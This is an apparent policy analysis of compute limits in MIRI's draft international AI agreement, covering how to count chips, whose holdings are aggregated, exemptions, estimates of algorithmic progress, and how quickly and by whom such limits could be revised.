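| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Speed of a 72-chip rack compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 80 | 17 | – |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 2,500 | 186 | 7 | 11 times |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 2,500 | 278 | 7 | 11 times |
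| Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 4 | 18 times |

Four Rubins exceed the limit by 1%. Nvidia sells a unit with four of them for scientific computing, so a laboratory that bought this unit would need a declared facility. Nvidia describes its Rubin figures as preliminary, and a small downward revision would bring the unit under the limit.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit, announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster is now covered if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. MIRI was concerned that many small linked sites might together exceed the training limit. The amendment makes no difference to H100s, because sixteen of them have exactly 1,280 GB. It matters for chips with more memory relative to their speed than H100s. For example, five Blackwell Ultras exceed the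 memory limit, but it takes seven to exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

The draft also needs to specify which precision counts. This used to matter little, but Nvidia put much of Rubin's improvement into shorter number formats. A Rubin performs 17,500 TFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, while an H100 performs 1,979, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A Rubin therefore equals almost nine H100s at 8 bits, but only about four at 16 bits.

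The draft defines an H100-equivalent as either 990 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision or a TPP of 15,840. TPP is the export-control score that multiplies speed by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for an H100, but a Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. It therefore takes four Rubins to exceed the limit if they are counted at 16 bits but only two at 8 bits, and a full rack is either 18 or 40 times the limit. American export rules avoid the ambiguity by using the precision that gives the highest TPP, and MIRI could do the same.

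### Chips, speed, memory, power or price

Counting chips is the simplest method, but each new generation would give owners more computing speed under the same limit. A limit on chip numbers would also encourage manufacturers to build bigger chips. It is also unclear what counts as one chip. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, records that Nvidia called its Rubin rack NVL144 and then went back to NVL72. The larger number counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Nvidia's data sheet also gives a total of 1,296 chips for the rack, including memory chips.

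Computing speed is a better unit because it determines how quickly an owner could finish a prohibited training run. A limit on total computing speed also allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. Officials already use this unit, since American licence applications for AI chips must state the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP), according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

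A speed limit encourages owners to look for chips that are more useful than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the total 8-bit speed of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links probably explain much of the difference.

A speed limit can also fail completely if it measures speed at the wrong precision, such as the 64-bit standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in 2006. Nvidia's GB200 rack performs 2,880 TFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, and its newer GB300 rack only 100. The newer rack is 29 times slower by the 2006 measure, although the two are equally fast at 16-bit precision and the newer one has more memory.

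Memory matters because it limits the size of the model that a cluster can hold. Memory per chip has grown 3.6-fold from the H100 to the Rubin, almost as much as 16-bit speed, so a memory limit also allows fewer chips as chips improve. Such a limit encourages owners to rely on slower memory that it does not count. For example, MIRI's limit ignores the ordinary memory attached to a server's general-purpose processors. Counting all memory would solve this, but the limit would then cover many servers unrelated to AI.

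A fixed limit on power draw would allow more computing over time, because newer chips do more with each watt. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the rating of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts, so sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubins for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each including the rest of the building. Twenty kilowatts can therefore supply eight Rubins, which together are twice as fast as the sixteen H100s. Owners could also run chips below full power, and chips in a warehouse draw no power at all, so power draw is a better measure of use than of possession. A power limit would also apply to bakeries as well as data centres unless someone checked what the electricity was for.

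Purchase value has similar problems. A limit of $500,000, the price of sixteen H100s in 2025, would allow more computing speed every year. Chips also lose value as they age, so a cluster could fall below the limit with no loss of computing speed. A value limit would encourage owners to buy second-hand, understate prices in deals between related companies, or choose gaming cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes gaming cards as arguably more cost-effective than data-centre chips.

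The next table converts a limit of sixteen H100s into each unit and shows how many Rubins an owner could have without exceeding it. It leaves out purchase value because prices vary so much between buyers.

| Unit | Limit equal to sixteen H100s | Rubins allowed | Their 16-bit speed in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 16 | 16 | 65 |
| Power | about 20 kW | 8 | 32 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 4 | 16 |
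| 16-bit speed | 15,840 TFLOP/s | 3 | 12 |
| Highest TPP | 253,440 | 1 | 4 |

A chip's highest TPP across precisions is probably the best main unit, because a manufacturer gains nothing by moving the chip's speed from one precision to another. A memory limit is a sensible addition. Power and price are more useful as clues for investigators than as legal limits. No unit based on hardware accounts for better algorithms, so even a well-chosen one needs revising.

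A regulator also has to say which hardware to measure. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition includes hardware that owners can repurpose for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists older AI chips, high-end gaming cards and ordinary processors with powerful AI modules as possible edge cases. Counting everything by speed makes the definition less important, since a slow chip adds little to the total, but the regulator still has to decide whether a company with 10,000 office laptops must count them.

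### Whose chips count together?

Under MIRI's definition, it mostly doesn't matter who owns the chips. If ten tenants each keep two H100s in one data centre, the building has 20 and the government must declare it, even though no tenant is near the limit. This helps with finding hardware, but a limit on total ownership, or any rule that punishes individual owners, must specify whose chips to add together.

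An ownership limit could add up all the chips under one ultimate parent, so that a company couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. American chip export rules offer a model. If a company's ultimate parent is based in a country under an arms embargo, the company faces the same restrictions as that country, wherever the company itself is located (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2024).

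Joint ventures are harder to count. If two companies each own half of a site with 100,000 chips, splitting the count gives them 50,000 each, but one partner may be able to use the whole site for a week. Counting all 100,000 against each partner is harsher but harder to exploit.

When chips are leased, one company owns them and another runs them. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) describes how the abandoned diffusion rule of 2025 handled this in its exemption for small orders. A buyer from the United States or a close ally could count an order against the yearly allowance of the company that would operate the chips, instead of its own. Because this was optional, the two companies could use whichever allowance had room. A stricter rule would always count leased chips against both the operator and the owner.

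The same approach would work for cloud computing, with each rented chip counted against both the cloud company and its customer. If chips counted only against their owners, the limit would miss developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Counting a chip twice does no harm when the limit applies to each company separately, but the government should not add the two figures together when estimating the national total.

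A rule for rented chips should count the most chips a customer holds at once, not the average. Running at half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in under six hours, which is as much as MIRI's draft allows for any one training run. Averaged over a month, that would count as only about 800 chips. The rule should also apply only to customers who can choose what the chips compute. Someone who asks a chatbot a question uses a cloud company's chips but has no control over them.

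Pooling is the reverse of splitting a holding among subsidiaries. Several owners, each below the limit, connect their chips and use them as one cluster. MIRI's draft forbids this and treats chips that work together as a single cluster, whoever owns them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites cryptocurrency mining as a precedent. Some participants might not know what the pool was for, so it would be fairest to hold the organiser and any members who did know responsible for the whole total, as with the buying rings for cold medicine.

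### Exempting a user, a product or a use

An exemption can cover a kind of user, such as universities, or a kind of product, such as gaming cards. It can also cover a particular use of the hardware, if inspectors can check what the owner is doing. The exemption for cold medicine covered a product, and it failed because the tablets still contained the controlled chemical and, for years, nobody kept track of the buyers. Any exemption for AI hardware should therefore be judged by whether someone could use the exempt hardware for prohibited training and whether anybody would notice.

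**Gamers** hardly need an exemption from MIRI's speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, so an owner would need 49 of those cards to exceed the limit, and most gaming computers have one. Exempting the cards by product would do little for gamers, but it would let a company legally fill a warehouse with them, much as traffickers bought tablets by the million.

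Aarne and Petrie think governments can probably exempt consumer chips, but only if they also try to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They argue that intelligence agencies would notice a state or a large company using consumer chips on a large scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, leaves consumer chips for later research. Consumer and data-center products are also becoming harder to distinguish, since Nvidia now sells a deskside computer based on the same family of chips as its GB300 racks.

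A product exemption would be safer if manufacturers made the exempt chips unsuitable for large clusters. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of any cluster. A gaming card that cannot join a large cluster would still run games, but this change would not help with the cards that people already own.

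**Universities** have a stronger claim to an exemption, because a single server with eight Rubins has twice the permitted speed and many laboratories will want one. But exempting one type of user encourages others to pass as that type. For example, a company could pay for a university's cluster and train its own models there. CFATS did not exempt universities but made reporting easier for them, which would also be a reasonable approach to chips. Under MIRI's draft, a laboratory could still train small models on up to sixteen H100s without asking anyone, and could use larger clusters remotely.

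**Scientific supercomputers** are not exempt under MIRI's draft, which lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. This is sensible, because scientists and AI developers now buy the same hardware. Nvidia advertises its four-Rubin unit for both simulating fluids and training language models, so an exemption for scientific products would cover machines well suited to AI.

The draft would let inspectors restrict the precision at which chips operate, to separate scientific computing from AI. That might have worked when scientific computers relied on dedicated 64-bit circuits. A Rubin chip performs 33 TFLOP/s on such circuits, but it can reach up to 200 TFLOP/s on matrix calculations by emulating 64-bit arithmetic on circuits designed mainly for AI. Switching off the AI circuits could therefore make some scientific work six times slower. Monitoring the programs that scientists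 run would hinder their work less.

**Medical and driving systems** can get special treatment under the draft, but only for training. The treaty's technical body could let a developer of self-driving cars exceed the 10^24-operation limit under supervision, or could presume approval for smaller runs. The chips would stay in a declared facility. This arrangement is much safer than the medicine exemption, because the developer must submit its code and data before training starts, and inspectors can see whether a supposed driving model is a general-purpose one.

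Read strictly, the draft might cover a depot of self-driving taxis, since each taxi carries an AI computer and all are parked in one place. Exempting chips inside finished products seems reasonable as long as removing and reusing the chips takes more work than buying others. The exemption for blister packs probably rested on similar reasoning and failed, so regulators should keep watching bulk sales of the exempt products.

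**Running existing models** is by far the largest exemption, because it covers services that hundreds of millions of people use. MIRI's draft allows it in declared facilities, where inspectors may check the owner's account by using cameras, measuring power and network use, or repeating some of the declared work. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, at least with 2025 methods, so connecting chips with slow cables can hinder training while still allowing models to run.

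*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls counting operations on the chip the most technically ambitious form of monitoring, although H100s already contain counters that engineers could adapt. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch it off. The exemption therefore fails safely, unlike the tablet sales, which shops made even when they could not tell a trafficker from a patient.

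The exemption assumes that running existing models is harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. But "existing" would include every model trained by the time the agreement took effect, so this judgement becomes less reliable the longer governments wait.

**The military** would be the most dangerous user to exempt, because a government that wanted to break the agreement could move its project to a base. MIRI's draft therefore keeps sensitive sites under monitoring, but gives foreign inspectors less physical access to them and relies more on automated checks. Governments would be unlikely to accept much more inspection than that. But inspectors would see least at the sites where a government would most want to hide something, and the automated checks meant to compensate are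 not ready. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip features secure enough to resist a capable state.

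## How low must the limit be, and how quickly does it stop working?

A limit on hardware slows training but does not prevent it, so the right limit depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system and how long someone could keep training in secret. The computation needed falls every year as methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about how fast.

### From chips to training time

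The length of a training run follows from a simple division:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

To test their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues assume H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation (half their rated speed in practice), which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 63 million seconds, or two years. The table repeats the calculation for other totals, and for 64 chips, the number that a critic of the draft proposed.

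| Training compute | What it marks | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | monitoring starts under MIRI's draft | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | most further training allowed on a model older than the agreement | 73 days | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | most training allowed for a new model | 2 years | 6 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | the largest training runs of 2025, by the critic's figure | 1,000 years | 250 years |

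MIRI thinks somebody might notice a project that had to stay hidden for two years. The limit on further training of existing models is much weaker, because an owner of sixteen H100s could reach it in ten weeks.

These times also depend on which chips the owner has. Three Rubins are within MIRI's limit when counted at 16 bits. If they ran at 8 bits and 50% utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 15 months.

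### Why sixteen?

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of sixteen partly because of these times. An owner at the limit can reach the level where monitoring starts, but could not practically reach the prohibited one. Few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They still leave open lowering the limit to eight later.

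By that account, a limit of sixteen is too low to enforce well. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of this size reliably. In terms of the floor-and-ceiling test for exported computers, MIRI based its limit on the ceiling and accepted that it might be below the floor.

The 10^24 FLOP figure is a guess at how much training compute is dangerous, and MIRI acknowledges that little supports it. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and forecasts based on error rates assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore set the ban's threshold a little below the compute used to train capable models that it did not consider dangerous, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the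 threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI calls the choice of threshold a gamble, and argues for caution by comparing it to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake.

The critic, writing in an online discussion of the draft, thought MIRI's limit was too strict. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and sixteen H100s at 16-bit precision would need 1,981 years to match one. The critic wanted a limit that would keep small owners about 50 years away from training such a model, even if methods became ten times more efficient. Sixteen chips would then need 198 years, so 64 would need about 50.

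MIRI replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training threshold. The critic was content if small owners could not match the best models of 2025, whereas MIRI wanted to keep them below a level 500 times lower. The two sides therefore disagree about which models are safe. The critic's calculation is also weak because it allows for only a tenfold improvement in methods. Another commenter pointed out that methods had improved by more than that in the previous 50 years. At the rates researchers have recently estimated, a tenfold gain takes between seven months and two years.

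### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that a dangerous system needs *M* times as much compute as an owner at the limit can use in a practical length of time. If better methods divide the requirement by *a* every year, then after *t* years the system needs only *M* ÷ *a*^*t* times as much. The limit stops working when that ratio reaches one, which happens when *a*^*t* = *M*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

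*t* = ln *M* ÷ ln *a*

For a hypothetical *M* of 1,000, the limit lasts 6.3 years if requirements fall threefold a year, three years if they fall tenfold, and 1.7 years if they fall sixtyfold.

A factor of a thousand is plausible. Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and the critic puts the largest training runs of 2025 at 5 × 10^26, a thousand times as much. On these assumptions, an owner with $500,000 of hardware could match the models from those runs within two to six years.

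Because the formula uses logarithms, changing the limit has a fairly small effect on how long it works. Cutting it from sixteen chips to eight would add about eight months at 3× a year, less than four months at 10× and two months at 60×. Raising it to 64 would subtract about 15, seven or four months at the same rates. The uncertainty about *a* changes the result by years, which is more than the months MIRI and its critic were arguing over.

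Pooling works the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that if developers can spread a training run over many sites, inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If a hundred clusters, each at the limit, could work together without losing speed, *M* would fall a hundredfold, and at 10× a year the limit would stop working two years sooner. Slow links between sites would reduce that speed, so the limit would lose less than two years.

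The two-year training time in MIRI's calculation also overstates the protection. A training run uses the methods available when it starts, so someone could get an equally capable model sooner by waiting for better methods before training. If methods improve tenfold a year, the quickest plan is to wait eight months and then train for five, for a total of 13 months. If they improve threefold a year, the quickest plan takes about 20 months.

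The same margin also shrinks while governments negotiate. MIRI published its draft in November 2025 and imagined it taking effect one to two years later. If methods improve tenfold a year, then after a two-year delay 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 10^26 FLOP when MIRI chose the number.

### How fast do requirements fall?

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× that other researchers derived from the prices of running open models. The price-based estimate supports the study's figure less than it seems to, because the cost of running a model and the cost of training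 it can fall at different rates.

The 2024 figure is best treated as a historical estimate. It covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and leaves out the later training that produced today's reasoning models. It also depends on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho has since acknowledged could have badly biased the result.

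In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho gives a new guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Published estimates for pre-training alone run from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. Epoch AI gets a lower rate, 2× to 5× a year, from GPT models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does far better on that test than GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train.

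Studies of how quickly others catch up with the leading developers give higher figures. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that combines ten tests. For each level of the index, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached it shrank. The weighted average across levels is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

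Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high figures more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, using roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given score falls about 40× a year, although the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

Scher's method is noisy, with rates for individual levels ranging from 2× to 30,000×. One commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the point. The commenter's other objections are stronger. Developers may train newer models to do well on the tests, and newer models often reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training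 to use. Even with these objections, the commenter still forecast a fall of about 13× for the following year.

Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a limit on small clusters, because the main worry is that their owners will reproduce what large companies have already built. As a measure of catch-up, 3× a year is probably too low.

### Do small owners get the same gains?

These rates might not apply to small owners, because some methods help more when a developer has more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for untested improvements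 brought the total to less than 100×, whereas Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues think two changes explain most of the gap, because their benefits grow with scale. The bigger one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, to Transformers, the kind used today. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The other change is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360× at 2023 compute levels, mostly from these two changes.

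They conclude that large developers gain more from better algorithms than small ones do. This is only mildly reassuring for a limit of sixteen H100s, because their small-scale experiments used far less compute than sixteen H100s can provide. They measured the gain of less than 100× at about 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about a second. Their compute level for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s perform in less than ten days. An owner at MIRI's limit therefore has enough compute to get nearly all the gains they attribute to scale.

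The study gives a reason to doubt that *a* stays constant. If methods help most at large scale, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall quickly while it was still very large and more slowly as it approached what a small owner has. The formula would underestimate how long the limit lasts. The evidence for this is weak, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude.

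In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gives an even lower estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. But small owners can also use better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | How long a limit lasts if *M* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 15 years |
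| Ho and colleagues in 2024, pre-training only | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3 years (10 to 1.8) |
| Scher, catch-up, overall view | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.3 years (10 to 1.3) |
| Scher, catch-up, weighted average | 60× | 1.7 years |

For planning, 10× a year seems a sensible central figure, though 3× or 30× would not be surprising. At 10×, a limit with a thousandfold margin would need revising well before its third year, unless governments managed to slow the research.

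### Cheaper chips

Better chips do not raise a limit written in computing speed, but they let more people afford the permitted amount. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing speed each year since 2023, after inflation. The 90% range is 36% to 66%.

Even at 30% a year, which is below that range, hardware that costs $500,000 now would cost about $36,000 after ten years. At 49%, it would cost about $9,300, which a keen hobbyist could afford. MIRI's argument that individuals rarely own that much would no longer hold.

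The price of compute has fallen unevenly. Chip speed per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then began roughly doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An official who checked in mid-2024 would have seen little reason to revise the limit.

Algorithmic progress is still the more urgent problem. If computing performance per dollar grows 49% a year, sixteen H100-equivalents would take more than eleven years to become as cheap as a $5,000 computer. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, a limit with a thousandfold margin would fail in three years, so it would become unsafe long before it inconvenienced ordinary people.

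A limit written in dollars would weaken as both chips and algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chip price-performance improves 1.49×, the combined rate is about 4.5× a year, and a thousandfold margin lasts 4.6 years rather than the 6.3 it would last if only algorithms improved.

### Does it matter if large owners stay ahead?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown are less worried about small owners catching up. They have argued that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets the biggest developers do more with their hardware, so the biggest developers tend to reach new capabilities first. Those developers can then look for dangers and warn others before the capabilities spread, although governments still have to prepare for the spread.

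Aarne and Petrie similarly expect small unregistered holdings to exist under any agreement, but they think an agreement could still govern the most powerful models, which are likely to pose the greatest risks to international security.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lead in years. The largest known data centre has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or about 94,000 times MIRI's limit. An owner at that limit who trained for as long as the data centre's owner would be about ten years behind at 3× a year, five at 10× and less than three at 60×.

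Whether such a lead protects anyone depends on the kind of harm. A software company with better AI than its attackers can find and fix flaws in its software before they can exploit them. Someone can still release a pathogen even if others have better AI, although five years' warning might be enough to develop a vaccine. Barnett considers a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, or substantially help to build a model that can, whatever models other people have.

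The argument about staying ahead also assumes that the large owners can keep advancing. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a new model above 10^24 FLOP without a special exemption, so the best lawful models would stay roughly where they were while any secret project caught up. A low threshold that only requires registration avoids this problem, since a registered company can keep improving its models. Governments that chose a halt would have to treat danger as absolute, rather than relative to the best lawful models, and so would need a much larger margin.

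### Longer answers and copied models

The formula counts only training compute, but an owner can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute on each answer. A reasoning model takes many steps to solve a problem, and a user can have it try many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more work on each answer.

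Ansari's hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate, which equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A tenfold drop in *M* shortens a limit's life by about two years at 3× a year and by one year at 10×. Scher's rates already include reasoning models, so this loss applies mainly to forecasts based on the older 3× figure.

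A limit on hardware restricts this somewhat, because long answers need chips too. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of extra work might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. That is plausible for a project that runs thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but less so for a single harmful task. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

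Distillation is a bigger problem for the limit. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the small one's training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. *M* therefore depends partly on what other people have released. When a large company publishes a more capable model, every small owner needs less compute to imitate it, even if nobody has invented a better algorithm. Distillation helps small owners catch up with the best existing models more than it helps them go beyond those models.

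Owners can also download a strong model and train it further. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They expect many of these models' weights to be public, so recalling them is not feasible.

Small machines can already run very capable models. Even the largest open models fit within the memory that MIRI's amended draft allows outside monitored sites. Qwen3-30B-A3B is far smaller, and its 30 billion weights take up about 15 GB at four bits each, which fits on a good gaming card. A possession limit that exempts ordinary computers will therefore do little to stop people from running models that already exist.

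### A high cap

A cap on the largest owners leaves a much smaller margin, because they already have close to the amount of compute that the most dangerous systems will need. An owner with one million H100-equivalents, running for a hundred days at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, can perform about 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, some 17 times as much as the largest runs of 2025. If a dangerous system now needs ten times what that owner can perform, a cap at this level lasts two years if the requirement falls 3× a year, one year at 10× and seven months at 60×.

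Without a cap, the developer would also add hardware. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. If a developer's compute grows at that rate and its methods improve 3× a year, its effective compute grows 15× a year. The table compares a developer that stays at the cap with one that starts from the same point and keeps growing.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to a dangerous system without the cap | With the cap | Delay |
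|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 60× | 5 months | 7 months | 2 months |

A high cap therefore gains time, and it gains the most when algorithms improve slowly. If they improved 60× a year, the cap would hardly be worth the political effort.

The delay could be longer than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers may overlook a good method if its benefits appear only in very large runs, and they list regulation among the limits on compute that could slow algorithmic progress. A high cap might therefore reduce both *a* and the amount of hardware. A low limit that leaves large registered owners unrestricted would not have this effect, because those owners could still experiment at full scale.

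A high cap is also easier to enforce if it is set early. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is already 1.5 times the cap in this example, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Sites of this size take about two years to build. If a government waited for one to open before setting a cap, it would have to order the owner to switch off chips that had cost billions of dollars, which is much harder than refusing a building permit.

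## Who could revise the limit, and by what rule?

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a limit with a thousandfold margin fails in three years, so someone has to lower it before then. A legislature could pass a new law, or a technical body could lower the limit using delegated powers. The original law could instead schedule cuts in advance or define the limit as a share of a changing quantity. Governments could also try to slow research on algorithms so that the limit needs little revision.

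Each approach has to cope with both gradual erosion of the limit and sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by 7.2×, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. They worry especially about jumps because these may come with little warning, whereas gradual erosion would give governments plenty of signs that a limit was failing.

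### How much margin a delay requires

Suppose a revision takes *L* years, from the first evidence that the limit is too high until owners have complied with the new one. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor of *a* each year, it falls by *a*^*L* during the delay. The old limit must therefore have started at least that far below the dangerous level:

initial margin = *a*^*L*

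A two-year delay requires a margin of 3² = 9 at 3× a year, or 10² = 100 at 10× a year. If a jump of 7.2× also happens during the delay, the margin must be multiplied by 7.2.

| Delay | A procedure of about that length | Margin at 3× a year | Margin at 10× a year | Margin at 10× with a 7.2× jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | an emergency order | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 1 year | adding a chemical to the UN tables | 3 | 10 | 72 |
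| 2 years | a yearly review, then a year to pass a law | 9 | 100 | 720 |
| 3 years | writing and passing the EU AI Act | 27 | 1,000 | 7,200 |

If the limit is slow to revise, it has to be set low enough to stay safe until the next revision, so it burdens small owners long before they could do any harm. Suppose 1,600 H100s were just enough to train a dangerous system in a practical length of time. Officials who needed two years to revise the limit would have to set it at about 178 H100s if the number needed fell 3× a year, and at 16 if it fell 10× a year.

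A better method makes every suitable chip more useful as soon as its owner adopts it. Even officials who could revise the limit within a month would therefore need almost a ninefold margin to allow for such a jump.

### Waiting for a new law or treaty

The simplest approach is to write a number into a law or treaty and change it only by amending that law or treaty. Owners then know how much compute they may own, and a new government cannot quietly weaken the limit. But treaties are especially hard to amend. According to Scher and colleagues, countries have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, or the Outer Space Treaty.

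Ordinary laws also take years. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) runs from the European Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, amendment in 2026 and full effect in 2028. At an improvement rate of 10× a year, the three years from proposal to publication would use up a thousandfold margin.

Amending a law can be quicker than writing one, but legislators may have priorities other than keeping a threshold up to date. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that supporters described as simplification. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

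*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has a weak one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update that definition. The review should at least draw attention to an outdated threshold, but the legislature still has to pass a bill to change it.

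### Giving the power to a technical body

A legislature can avoid some of this delay by letting officials change the number themselves. The EU AI Act lets the Commission update the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments get at least three months to object, but they do not have to pass anything. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend following this model and having a panel of experts meet regularly to review the limits.

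The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that countries can delegate the power to lower a limit as well as raise it. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already controls by a two-thirds vote. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification by national parliaments. The original treaty only required members to halve production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but by 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

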